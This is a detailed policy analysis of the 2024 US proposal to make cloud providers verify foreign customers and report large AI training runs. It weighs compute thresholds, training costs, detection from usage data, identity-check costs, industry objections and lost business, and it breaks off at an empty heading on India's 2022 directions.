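A provider knows which chips it rented out, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other information in the report. It would then have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete", including the customer's account of its own security failures. In the preamble, the bureau described a much shorter report, containing only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run.

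The provider had 15 days to file, 15 days to answer follow-up questions, and 15 days to correct an error once it knew of one. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The supplier's deadline might therefore already have passed if a reseller discovered two months into a contract that a client was training a large model. A supplier had to suspend any foreign reseller that failed to report and did not fix the problem.

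### The knowledge standard and the missing threshold

A provider had to report only transactions it had "knowledge" of. As with resellers' failings, knowledge included awareness of a high probability. The bureau set a stricter standard in its discussion of penalties, where it wrote that a provider would be in violation if it "knows or should know" of a transaction and fails to report it.

Either standard is hard to apply to something that only "could" happen. A provider that leases 30,000 AI chips to a company in Paris for three months knows the company could train a large model on them, even if the company says it will only run existing models for its users.

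The bureau also left open how large a model had to be, planning to publish the technical conditions later in "interpretive rules" that it would update as the technology advanced. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that almost any AI model could help a criminal, even one that only generates phone numbers to dial, so providers would have to report every foreign customer who worked with AI. It also objected that the department apparently meant to set the conditions without public comment.

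The first objection would have been much weaker once the department published a number. The second is more serious, because that number would have determined how many customers a provider had to monitor, and the department could have changed it without consulting the companies affected.

### What a reportable run costs

Order 14110, since revoked, used a general threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The rental cost of a run that size follows from the speed of the chips:

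*chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second at full speed × utilization × 3,600)*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, equivalent to 32,500 chips running for 90 days. Renting the chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $175 million. The total would be $105 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and $280 million at $4.

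In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that a run of this size needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 130 million chip-hours, which would cost $324 million at the same rent. They assumed 34 percent utilization, but that alone would raise the earlier figure only to 83 million chip-hours, so they probably also assumed a slower chip or left a margin. Other choices would lower the cost. For example, an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and newer chips do more work per hour, though they also rent for more.

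The department made two estimates of how long reporting would take. In its analysis of small businesses, it assumed an average of 20 minutes per report, or $39 of a manager's time. In its cost tables, it assumed that each affected firm would need one day to one week of a manager's time and half a week to a week of a lawyer's time every year, at a total cost of $4,084 to $11,000. The second estimate also covers paperwork from foreign resellers. Its high case totals 80 hours, enough for 240 reports at 20 minutes each, which is far more than any provider was likely to file.

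Twenty minutes might be enough for the short report described in the preamble, but it is hardly enough for one that includes a customer's security record. Even if a report took the full two weeks of staff time, its $11,000 cost would be 0.006 percent of a $175 million sale.

### How many runs are that large

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Epoch AI list from mid-2025 includes one other such model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate of its training compute is speculative. Several other models on the list have no estimate, and some may also have passed the threshold.

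The next table shows how the cost of a run and the number of models vary with the threshold. The counts are Epoch AI's from mid-2025 and include models from all countries.

| Operations | H100 chip-hours | Rent at $2.50 an hour | An $11,000 report as a share of the rent | Models above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $175,000 | 6% | At least 324 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $17.5 million | 0.06% | 33 |
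| 10^26 | 70 million | $175 million | 0.006% | 2 |

American providers would have had to report only training runs by foreign customers. Of the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, seven came from foreign companies, and the largest, China's GLM-4-Plus, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25. At a threshold of 10^26, none of the models with a compute estimate would have required a report by mid-2025.

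The number has probably grown quickly since. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and that more than 200 would by the start of 2030. If foreign companies trained the same share of those 30 models as they did of the earlier 33, they would account for about six, some of them trained on the companies' own machines or through a provider outside the United States. Six reports at $11,000 each would cost $66,000. In its high case, the department expected American firms to spend $15.2 million a year on reports about AI training and reports from resellers.

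That count could be far too low because the proposal is ambiguous about which operations the threshold covers. Epoch AI counts only new models, not versions later adapted from them with a little extra training. The proposal defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and the bureau suggested that the threshold might refer to the operations used in a model's original training. On that reading, a startup in Nairobi that downloaded a very large open model and adapted it on eight rented chips might have been training a reportable model. Reports could then have run into the thousands, many of them about customers who spent a few hundred dollars. The department could have avoided this by counting only operations on the provider's own machines.

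### What a provider can see

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run on their servers, so they cannot know when a customer is training an AI model, let alone whether the model meets a technical standard. The coalition added that even if providers could see the software, few would employ anyone able to judge it. Providers would have to either report far too much or start monitoring their customers.

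Heim and colleagues examined what providers already record, using public documents, privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most a customer could have computed |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many machines are working on one job |
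| How busy each chip is | Some do | Roughly how much the customer computed |
| Code and training data | No | What the model is learning |

The coalition is right about the last row. Providers design their services so that they cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data, and customers rely on this. If the department had defined reportable models by their abilities or their training data, providers could not have identified them without asking customers.

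But a threshold based on the number of operations requires only billing records and the formula above. A customer who rents 100 H100s for a year uses 876,000 chip-hours, about 1 percent of what a 10^26-operation run needs, so the provider can rule out such a run on those machines without knowing anything about the software. The same arithmetic excludes most of the coalition's members. A host with 1,000 H100s would need all of them for eight years to complete one such run, and a company that only resolves domain names has no AI chips to rent.

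Providers cannot tell from billing records what the remaining customers are doing. Seventy million chip-hours might go into one large model, a hundred smaller ones, or a chatbot that answers questions for millions of people. These uses differ in their chip and network activity. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchanges little data with the internet. A chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers.

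Software can learn to recognize such patterns. In one experiment the paper cites, programs distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy, using data from a university computing cluster. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would hold in commercial data centers, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

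The errors matter more when the provider tests more customers. If it ran the software on 100,000 accounts, a 5 percent error rate would produce 5,000 mistakes. If it first used billing records to narrow the list to 20 accounts, it could expect one mistake, which an employee could probably clear up with a phone call.

### Taking the customer's word

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed letting providers rely on customers' own certifications. A foreign customer would state whether its model met the department's conditions, and a provider that accepted the statement would have met its obligation.

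Relying on a customer's certificate would be cheap, and the customer is the best source for much of the report. It knows how many operations it plans to use, when it will start and whether anyone has stolen its models. But a customer with something to hide could give false answers. The coalition's request, as written, makes no exception for a provider that has reason to think the certificate is false. Under the communications rule the coalition cited as a precedent, a video distributor loses its protection if it knew or should have known that a program maker's certificate was untrue.

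Heim and colleagues suggest combining customer declarations with usage data. A provider would list the hardware packages powerful enough for very large runs and ask the customers who rent them to declare what they are doing. It would then compare each declaration with the usage data and follow up where the two did not match. For example, it would question a customer who claims to run a chatbot but sends almost nothing to the internet for two months. The coalition's safe harbor would come close to this arrangement if it excluded certificates that the usage data contradicted.

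### The cost of finding out

The department's tables include the time to receive, review and submit reports, but no separate estimate for identifying which customers to report. Yet the department expected providers to have tools for detecting large training runs, since the proposal required them to describe those tools in their certifications.

The cost depends on how many customers a provider has to examine. For example, a large provider might have an engineer spend a month on a filter that flags any foreign customer who uses more than a tenth of the threshold. If 20 customers a year exceeded that level, and each took a manager one day and a lawyer two hours, the first year would cost about $46,000 at the department's wage rates, using the manager's rate for the engineer. That is more than the cost of four reports, but those 20 customers would together pay the provider at least $350 million.

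A system that monitored every customer's activity would be much more expensive. Building it might take four engineers a year, or about $1 million, and someone would have to investigate its false alarms. The provider would also have to explain in its terms of service what it was measuring and why. The proposal did not clearly require such a system, but a provider worried about the "should know" standard might have built one anyway.

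Penalties also encourage providers to report too much. The maximum civil fine for a $175 million run would be $350 million. If a report costs $11,000, a provider that considered only these two amounts would file whenever it saw more than about a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting the maximum fine for not reporting. It would probably report nearly every foreign customer with enough chips, whatever the customer said the chips were for.

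Such over-reporting is affordable if it is limited to the largest customers. The coalition feared that providers would instead report every foreign customer who used AI. If that led to 10,000 reports at 20 minutes each, providers would spend about $390,000. Reviewing them would cost the government about $20 million if two officials spent ten hours each on a report, as the department assumed for other notifications. The few important reports would also be harder to find.

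### Runs split between providers

A customer could avoid a report by splitting a training run among providers so that none saw enough of it to require one. The customer might train a model halfway on one company's machines, then copy it to another's and continue there. Some bank customers avoid reports in a similar way, by breaking a large cash deposit into several small ones.

Splitting a run between accounts at one provider is fairly easy to detect, because the provider has all the records. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting it between providers is hard when the threshold is just above the size of current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This argument is good for runs far above the threshold but weak for runs just above it. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the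 estimate for Claude Opus 4, would only have to be split between two providers.

Providers can catch some training runs split between companies by checking the speed of computing as well as the total. A customer who rents 32,500 chips for 45 days from each of two companies reaches only half the reporting threshold at each, but each company can see a cluster large enough for a reportable run. But a provider using this test would also have to question customers who rented many chips for a short, innocent job.

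Providers could also share usage data, but they compete with each other, and exchanging details about customers might break antitrust law. A lower threshold would avoid that problem, because each provider would report its part of the run and the department could add the parts together. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a customer would need more than ten providers to hide a run of 10^26. The foreign models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have led to at most seven reports, or 11 if their developers had split the runs into as many reportable parts as possible. At $11,000 each, 11 reports would cost $121,000.

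The department could add together the parts of a training run split among providers only if it knew that they belonged to the same customer, who might have used a different front company with each provider. To establish this, the providers would have to trace each company's owners. For a customer who spends $17.5 million, a $3,500 review of the kind banks carry out would add only 0.02 percent to the cost.

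## What providers already do against fraud, and what the rule would add

Cloud providers already check new customers to some extent, because customers who never pay or who use rented servers for crime cost them money. The relevant cost of the 2024 proposal is therefore what it would add to the work providers would do anyway. It would add very little to the cost of collecting names, contact details and payment data. Most of the added cost would come from verifying customers who have raised no suspicion, finding out who owns corporate customers, and doing paperwork for the government.

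### Signing up for a server

Amazon Web Services (AWS) asks new customers for an email address, contact details and a valid payment method, according to its sign-up instructions. It checks the billing address and sends a code to the customer's phone. The customer may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. The address given for the card must match the bank's records, and a small hold stays on the card for three to five days, according to another AWS guide.

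None of these steps requires an identity document such as a passport. The hold shows that the card works, and the code shows that the customer has access to the phone number. A thief with stolen card details and a prepaid phone could pass both checks, at least until the cardholder noticed.

Providers therefore keep watching accounts after they open. The fullest public description of how they do this is in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members are senior people from technology and telecommunications companies. Some providers refuse an account if the postal address, telephone number and IP address point to different places. Some give new customers only a small amount of computing and raise the limit as trust builds. Others train software on past fraudulent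 accounts and use it to score each new one.

Most providers cannot see what a customer runs, but they can watch for unusual use, late payments and complaints from outsiders. They may also block the network port that spammers use to send email, or slow a sudden flood of outgoing traffic. If an account looks suspicious, they can suspend it while they investigate, usually without involving the police.

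American companies also may not do business with people on the government's sanctions lists, which gives providers a legal reason to screen customers' names.

NSTAC found that small and medium-sized providers often lack the tools and expertise for these practices, partly because of cost and partly because nobody has settled which protections a provider should have. A rule would therefore add the most work for providers with the fewest protections in place, and it may also do the most good there.

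### Hosts that ask some customers for identity papers

Some hosts ask for a passport, but only from some customers. The German company Hetzner may ask a customer to verify an account before it processes an order. The customer can send a copy of an identity document or prepay by credit card, according to Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ*. According to *Identity verification*, the host netcup offers a similar choice and gives the customer 14 days to complete the check. The South African host xneelo gives each new account points for features often associated with fraud. Customers whose accounts it flags must send a color copy of an identity document and proof of address, such as a utility bill.

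The prepayment option suggests that these checks mainly protect the host against unpaid bills. Once the customer has paid, the host no longer needs to know who they are for that purpose, though an investigator tracing an attack still would. The 2024 proposal would not have let foreign customers avoid verification by paying in advance, so even a host with a working document check would have had to verify many more people, by that method or another.

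India already requires cloud providers to keep validated names, addresses and contact details for their customers, under directions issued in April 2022 by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, according to *Customer validation* by the Indian cloud company E2E Networks. The company lets Indian customers prove their identity with a national identity number and a code sent to the phone linked to it. An Indian organization that has supplied its tax number can instead make a payment of any amount. Foreign customers photograph a passport, driving license or national identity card through Stripe, the company says.

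The Indian directions also apply to AWS. If a customer's contact or billing address is in India, AWS must validate the customer's identity before giving access, and the name on the account must exactly match the name on the document, according to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*. AWS separately checks identity and business documents for its software marketplace, and rechecking changed details can take up to seven business days. At least one very large American provider has therefore built much of what the proposal would have required, and would mainly have had to extend it to more countries and customers.

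### What fraud costs, and why hosts check selectively

Customers who abuse a service often do not pay for it. NSTAC lists unpaid bills among the reasons providers spend money to prevent abuse, as well as damage to their reputation and service reliability.

Mining cryptocurrency is an obvious use for computing that a fraudster does not intend to pay for, because it turns computing directly into money. It can be profitable for him even when the coins are worth much less than the computing. In April 2024, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a Nebraska man with cheating two cloud providers out of more than $3.5 million of computing and using it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said he had opened accounts in the names of companies he controlled, persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer his bills, and deflected their questions about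 his unpaid balance.

A provider could buy about a million automated identity checks for $3.5 million, at the earlier figure of $3.45 each. But this customer lived in the United States, so the proposal's identity checks on foreigners would not have applied to him. Monitoring his bills more closely would have helped more than checking his identity. The case is also weak evidence of typical losses, which providers rarely publish.

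A provider that cares only about its own losses should check a customer's identity when:

*chance of fraud × loss per fraud × chance that the check prevents it > cost of the check*

Assume that a fraud costs a host $500 and that an identity check prevents half of the frauds. If one in ten flagged customers is a fraudster, checking a flagged customer saves $25 on average, well above the $3.45 cost of the check. If only one in 500 of the other customers is a fraudster, checking one of them saves 50 cents on average, so the host loses $2.95 per check.

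This explains why a sensible host might ask only 5 percent of its customers for identity documents. A host with 20,000 new foreign customers a year would already check 1,000 of them. Checking the other 19,000 would cost about $65,600 and prevent about $9,500 of fraud, for a net cost of about $56,000. Its existing practice would reduce the number of new checks by only 5 percent. It would save more on set-up, because it already has a vendor, a form for uploading documents and a procedure for failed checks.

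A provider that considers only its own losses ignores harm to other people. A customer who pays on time while attacking a hospital costs the provider little, so such a provider will check too few of these customers. This is the best economic argument for a legal requirement, and it holds even if the requirement costs providers money.

### The requirements one by one

The next table compares the proposal's main requirements with usual practice. "Low" means a provider would mostly reuse what its billing system holds, "moderate" means it would have to extend an existing system, and "high" means it would need a new process with regular work by staff or a vendor. The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

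| Requirement for foreign customers | Usual practice | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, email and telephone | Collected for billing | Low |
| Means and source of payment | Collected for paid accounts, often not for free ones | Low |
| A company's other trading names and place of incorporation | Sometimes collected | Low |
| Checks against government lists | Sanctions law already gives a reason to screen | Low |
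| Deciding whether a customer is foreign | Billing and IP addresses give a good indication | Moderate |
| IP address and time of each access | Available to providers, but not necessarily kept with identity records | Moderate |
| Records of evidence and discrepancies, kept for two years after closure | Partly kept, for billing and investigations | Moderate |
| Verified identity | Card and telephone checks for most, documents for a few | High if most customers need documents |
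| Beneficial owners | Rarely requested | High |
| Periodic rechecks and news of ownership changes | Behavior monitored, ownership not | High for companies |
| Written program and yearly certification | New in this form | Moderate, but high for small hosts |

The payment requirement is less intrusive than it looks, because the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the payment details as alternatives. A provider that leaves card numbers with its payment processor could presumably keep a transaction identifier instead. The requirement is harder to meet for free accounts, because there may be no payment to record.

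Access logs would be cheap to store. If each entry takes 200 bytes and a customer makes ten entries a day, a year's logs for a million customers fill 730 gigabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $15 a month. Customers who manage their servers with software may produce a thousand times as many entries. If every customer did so, storage would cost about $15,000 a month. The engineering would probably cost more than the storage, because the provider would have to link each entry to a verified person, restrict access to it and delete it at the right time.

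Identity verification is the hardest requirement to rate, because the proposal allowed methods that do not involve documents. The bureau asked whether it should require particular methods, "such as email or payment verification", for all prospective customers. If matching a card to a billing address and sending a code to a telephone were enough for ordinary customers, many providers would already be doing most of the verification. The host in the earlier example might then have needed no new document checks, but it would have needed 19,000 if the bureau expected a passport from every foreign customer.

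There is a reasonable case both for accepting card and telephone checks under the rule and for requiring more. These checks are cheap, and banks and telephone companies have often identified their own customers. But hackers with stolen cards already pass them, so a rule that accepted them for everyone would do little beyond improving records. A rule that made false identities much harder to use would cost more.

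### The department's case

In the proposal, the Commerce Department said it believed that many providers and their foreign resellers already collected the required information. If so, the rule would have set a common minimum that required little change from careful providers and more from the rest.

This is a good argument for the top half of the table, but collecting a name is different from verifying it. Also, the 2021 commenters listed only email addresses and payment methods as normal requirements.

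The department also made little use of the argument in its own estimate. In the low case, existing programs saved five of the core providers about $59,000 a year in total, and in the high case they saved nothing. The estimate counted the full 20 minutes per account for every other firm, including any time spent on details the firm already had. If existing data saved half of the 20 minutes, the cost of checks in the high case would fall from $71.5 million to about $36 million. A separate estimate of the marginal cost would have made the department's belief about existing practice easier to test.

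### The industry's case

The industry replies that providers would have to redesign sign-up systems built for billing. To show the scale of the work, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey of corporate banks in which 97 percent had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees managing KYC. The department expected customer checks to take less than one hour a day. The bank figures are weak evidence of what a web host would need, but they show how large KYC programs can become.

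The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, raised a related objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. It argued that when customers have no electronic identity, verification is manual and most cloud providers are not equipped to inspect papers from all over the world in many languages. The second point is stronger than the first, because software now reads and compares documents, and hosts use it. Hetzner has replaced a manual process with automated document and selfie checks, according to The Paypers' *Hetzner teams up with iDenfy to optimise identity verification at onboarding*. Company registration papers are harder to check, and software still leaves some cases for staff.

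The coalition's more serious argument is that a rule meant to reduce abuse could weaken the systems that detect it. Providers employ specialists to look for malicious use, and these specialists have to keep changing their methods as attackers change theirs. The coalition warned that money spent on collecting personal information would not be available for this work.

This matters more for small providers than for large ones. In the department's high case, the work takes 751 hours a year. At a small host with one employee working on abuse, that is more than a third of the employee's working year. A provider with a million new accounts that automated its checks and reviewed 5 percent of them, at 20 minutes each, would need about eight full-time reviewers, which is a small number for a company of that size.

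A provider could instead hire more people for compliance, which would lower its profit without taking staff from security. Some of the compliance work would also help against fraud. A verified name helps an abuse team recognize a customer it has already expelled, and a false document may expose a fraud before the first bill. Certifications and written program updates help less. The coalition's warning is therefore most convincing for small hosts and for the paperwork, and least convincing for checks on customers who already look suspicious.

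### NSTAC's finding that the checks would not reduce abuse

NSTAC, a committee that advises the government, concluded that requiring providers to verify foreign customers, as Executive Order 13984 described, "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The committee approved its recommendations on 26 September 2023, four months before the department published its proposal (Blumenfeld, 2023, *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*).

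NSTAC based its doubts largely on what companies, officials and other experts told it. The hackers who most worry investigators, such as those working for foreign governments, are also the best able to get past an identity check. They can pass as Americans by using a hijacked American computer, an American telephone number or a false address. A check aimed only at foreigners gives them another reason to do so.

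Attackers can avoid opening an account by breaking into someone else's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for accounts their owners no longer use. An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop someone from taking over an account whose honest owner passed the check years ago. ITIF gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years.

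Some of NSTAC's witnesses argued that the checks would make matters worse by increasing demand for stolen identities and driving hackers to uncooperative providers abroad. American investigators can compel a provider in the United States to hand over records, but they often have to ask a foreign government for help getting records from a provider abroad, and that help may arrive long after the hackers have gone.

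NSTAC's conclusion should be taken seriously because the committee heard from both government and industry, and one government witness admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The conclusion is still open to several objections.

NSTAC had no rigorous studies of the policies it compared, and it acknowledged that this made it hard to estimate the value of any solution, including its own. The lack of data shows only that nobody had measured the checks' effect, but the coalition treated it as showing that the checks would fail.

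The White House had also asked NSTAC for ideas that would preserve "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", so the committee was unlikely to recommend a mandate. Its members come from industries that such rules would affect, but neither fact makes the finding wrong.

The proposal also differed from what NSTAC had considered, because the department later left out the national identification information that NSTAC's finding refers to. Witnesses had complained that abusers are often out of reach because they buy through foreign resellers, and the department later extended the duty to those resellers. The extension improved coverage but did not make the rule more likely to stop a hacker with a good false identity.

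NSTAC also applied a stricter test to identity checks than to the practices it favored. It valued quotas, scoring and monitoring because they make attacks harder, while accepting that they do not stop every attacker. Identity checks might also make attacks harder for a less skilled criminal who now needs only a stolen card. Some officials wanted the checks partly for the records they would produce. Even a false identity can help an investigator if the same telephone number or payment account appears at several providers, though private-sector witnesses doubted that this would happen often.

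India's directions were already more than a year old when NSTAC wrote, in its discussion of privacy, that no comparable KYC regime for internet companies existed outside the United States. That claim is too strong.

NSTAC wanted a task force of officials and companies to write down the best anti-abuse practices before the department required anyone to collect data. Providers that followed these practices could then have received the exemption from identity checks. ITIF went further, suggesting that providers with good security be exempt from the start and that only those that neglected abuse take on extra duties. Under either plan, the rule would have added almost no cost for a provider that already fought abuse well. The department would have needed a way to tell good programs from bad ones, and in its proposal it asked commenters whether suitable best practices existed.

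### AI companies that verify customers by choice

Some AI companies also verify customers, though no law requires them to. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a "verified organization" status for developers who use its models through their own software. To unlock some of its most advanced models, a person at the organization has to present a government identity document from a supported country. OpenAI said it did this because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Each document can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under a series of new company names.

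OpenAI's choice suggests that a technology company can check customers' documents in many countries at a cost it finds acceptable. It also supports one reply to NSTAC, which is that a check may still be worth having if it slows down repeat offenders, even if a determined criminal can evade it.

OpenAI asks for much less than the proposal did. It verifies one person at a company rather than everyone who owns at least a quarter of it, and it can leave its less capable models open to developers who decline verification. Like Hetzner and xneelo, it chose when to require identity documents. Under the proposal, a cloud provider would have had to verify a foreign student renting a $5 server as well as a laboratory renting thousands of chips, though it could have used a lighter method for the student.

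### The data that would settle the marginal cost

Providers could answer most of the cost question from their own records. For each item in the table, they would need to report the share of new foreign accounts for which they already hold the information and the share for which they have verified it. They would also need to report how many customers they already ask for documents, how long staff spend on difficult cases, and how many corporate customers have named their owners. Separate figures from a few dozen providers of different sizes would be more useful than one industry-wide figure, which would hide the small hosts that do little checking today.

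A provider could measure the rest by running the full check on 2,000 foreign customers picked at random from those who had raised no suspicion, which would cost about $6,900. If 5 percent needed a manual review, the sample would measure that share to within about one percentage point. AWS could learn something similar by comparing its Indian accounts from before and after it began validating identities, and Hetzner could compare the staff time per check before and after it automated the process.

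Measuring the effect on fraud would require far more customers. If one in 500 customers who raise no suspicion is a fraudster, a sample of 2,000 such customers would contain about four fraudsters, too few to show whether the checks stopped any. Providers would have to pool results from hundreds of thousands of accounts, and they would still see mainly the frauds that cost them money. To count attacks on other people, they would need to match reports from victims and investigators to the accounts the attackers used.

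## Customers lost to friction and foreign competitors

Providers can also lose honest customers because of identity checks. Some give up partway through a longer sign-up, some leave while they wait for approval, and some fail a check they should have passed. Others choose a provider in another country that asks for less information. The Department of Commerce's estimate includes none of these losses, though for some providers they could exceed the cost of the checks.

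### Customers who give up at sign-up

The loss from a longer sign-up is roughly this:

*lost margin = sign-ups × extra abandonment × margin per customer*

Sign-ups here are the people who would have become paying customers without the check, and extra abandonment is the share of them who leave because of the check. The margin is what a customer pays over the life of the account, minus the cost of serving that customer.

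It is hard to estimate how many legitimate customers identity checks would drive away. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold personal details, such as wanting to avoid unsolicited messages, fearing data theft, or disliking being watched. It predicted that the checks would deter some of them and lead others to give false information, but it did not estimate how many. Neither the department nor ITIF offered a figure.

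The margin per customer is also uncertain, but one provider's revenue gives a clue. DigitalOcean (2026), an American cloud provider popular with small software companies, describes itself as a "$1B" business with more than 640,000 customers. If the $1 billion is yearly revenue, the average customer pays about $1,560 a year, while someone who rents a single $5-a-month server pays $60.

The next table applies the formula to a provider with 20,000 foreign sign-ups a year, assuming that customers stay for three years and that the provider keeps 40 percent of what they pay. The margin is then $72 on a $5-a-month server and $1,875 on DigitalOcean's average customer.

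| Extra abandonment (assumed) | Customers lost | Margin lost, $5 servers | Margin lost, DigitalOcean's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 200 | $14,400 | $375,000 |
| 5 percent | 1,000 | $72,000 | $1.9 million |
| 20 percent | 4,000 | $288,000 | $7.5 million |

Checking all 20,000 applicants at the earlier figure of $3.45 each would cost $69,000. For a host that rents out $5 servers, the lost margin exceeds that cost once about one applicant in 20 gives up. At DigitalOcean's average, the threshold is one in 540. In the department's high case of 1.8 million new accounts, 5 percent abandonment would cost about $6.6 million if every customer rented a $5 server. At DigitalOcean's average, it would cost $172 million, as much as the department's whole high estimate.

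The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because a few large customers pull up DigitalOcean's average, and a company about to spend thousands of dollars on servers is unlikely to leave because it is asked for a passport photograph. The customers who give up will mostly be those least committed to buying.

Some of the lost customers will also be fraudsters, whose departure saves the provider money. If a host of $5 servers loses 1,000 customers at 5 percent abandonment, and 50 of them would each have cost it $500 in fraud, it avoids $25,000 in fraud losses. Its net loss falls from $72,000 to about $43,000.

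A provider could measure how many more applicants give up because of the identity check by requiring it for a random half of 4,000 foreign applicants. If about 60 percent of those without the check completed their sign-up, the trial would measure the difference to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough for a low-priced web host, but not nearly precise enough for a provider that loses money if the check drives away one applicant in 540.

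Such a trial would also overstate the loss to the American industry as a whole. Some of the people who left would sign up with another American provider, and under a rule that provider would have to check them too.

### Delays and wrongful refusals

Automated checks take seconds, but an applicant whose case needs a human reviewer may wait much longer. If 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants need one and a fifth of those go elsewhere, the host of $5 servers loses another $14,400. It could avoid much of this loss by letting applicants use a restricted account while they wait, so the department's open question about early access matters commercially. The Indian cloud company E2E Networks does not let new customers create anything until it has confirmed their identity.

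Wrongly refusing a customer costs a provider as much as losing one who abandons sign-up, and the refused customer was willing to cooperate. A post on AWS's user forum, *Unable to Complete AWS Customer Verification*, shows how this can happen. The writer, in India, had only an Aadhaar card, the country's national identity card. The sign-up page listed four other documents but not Aadhaar, and customer support gave no clear answer. Other Indian providers accept Aadhaar, so the obstacle was AWS's list of documents, not the law. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a provider serving 190 countries, as DigitalOcean does, would have to decide which documents to accept from each.

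A provider has to weigh wrongful refusals against fraud. With a margin of $72 and a loss of $500 per fraud, refusing a doubtful applicant pays only if the chance of fraud is above:

*72 ÷ (72 + 500) = 12.6 percent*

A provider that also fears a $250,000 penalty will refuse people who are much less likely to be dishonest. Most of the people it refuses will be honest, and it may never learn how many, because refused customers seldom come back to prove their identity.

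### The argument that foreign buyers would go elsewhere

ITIF argued in its comments that law-abiding foreigners might choose a non-American provider to avoid the rule. Its argument is more about trust than about the time a check takes. Foreign customers already worry about the US government's access to their data, partly because of the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Making providers collect passports for possible use by investigators would add to that worry. ITIF warned that the rule could create "the appearance, if not the reality" of inappropriate interference.

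The think tank also expected foreign governments to respond. France has a security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, whose conditions in effect keep American companies from qualifying as "trusted". ITIF thought that France could use the new rule to justify more such restrictions and that the European Union would "inevitably" act against the rule.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that foreign competitors could offer more privacy and lower prices because they would not have to rebuild their sign-up systems. It expected this advantage to be greatest with corporate customers, who would have to disclose their owners and keep that information current.

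Both groups describe plausible motives, but neither estimates how many customers would act on them. Customers who distrust the American government already have reason to avoid American providers, so the rule would be responsible only for losing those who would otherwise have used them. It also would not have given the government routine access to customer files.

ITIF's argument is stronger for reports on AI training, which would have named the customer to the government. ITIF pointed out that a company's use of cloud computing may involve trade secrets. Losing one $175 million training run would cost a provider $70 million at a 40 percent margin. That is more than four times the department's high estimate of $15.2 million a year for all reports on training runs and all reports from resellers. But the customer would have to find another supplier with tens of thousands of advanced chips, and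 few suppliers other than American companies have that many.

### Market share and the cost of moving

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure. Their size makes them hard to replace for a customer who needs data centers on several continents, but it also means that even a small percentage loss would be a large sum. At the same 40 percent margin, a provider with $10 billion in annual foreign revenue would give up $40 million a year if it lost 1 percent of that revenue.

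Switching cloud providers is expensive for large companies. For a company that pays $10,000 a month and has built its software around one provider's tools, a move that takes two engineers three months would cost about $123,000 at the department's manager rate. Spending ten hours gathering ownership papers would cost about $1,200. The paperwork alone would not be a reason to leave, though the company might still do so if its owners strongly objected to being named.

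Small customers can leave easily. Someone with one website on a $5 server might move it in an afternoon, and a new customer has nothing to move. Small hosts would have more trouble matching foreign prices because they would have to recover the set-up cost of compliance from fewer customers.

A customer who leaves might still face identity checks, since Hetzner and netcup check some of their customers and Indian providers have to check all of theirs.

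If customers did leave for foreign providers, new and small customers would therefore probably be the first to go. American providers' share of foreign sign-ups would fall slowly, and the decline would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary competition.

### Selling through a foreign subsidiary

The 2024 proposal did not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, so an American company could have kept some of its foreign customers by serving them without the check through, say, an Irish subsidiary with its own servers and contracts.

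Excluding foreign subsidiaries from the rule would have reduced the commercial loss, but also the rule's value to investigators. The exclusion did not help a subsidiary that only resold its parent's services. A very large provider could afford a separate operation abroad, and may already have one, but a host with ten employees could not. A subsidiary also would not have satisfied customers who objected to American ownership.

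### India's 2022 directions

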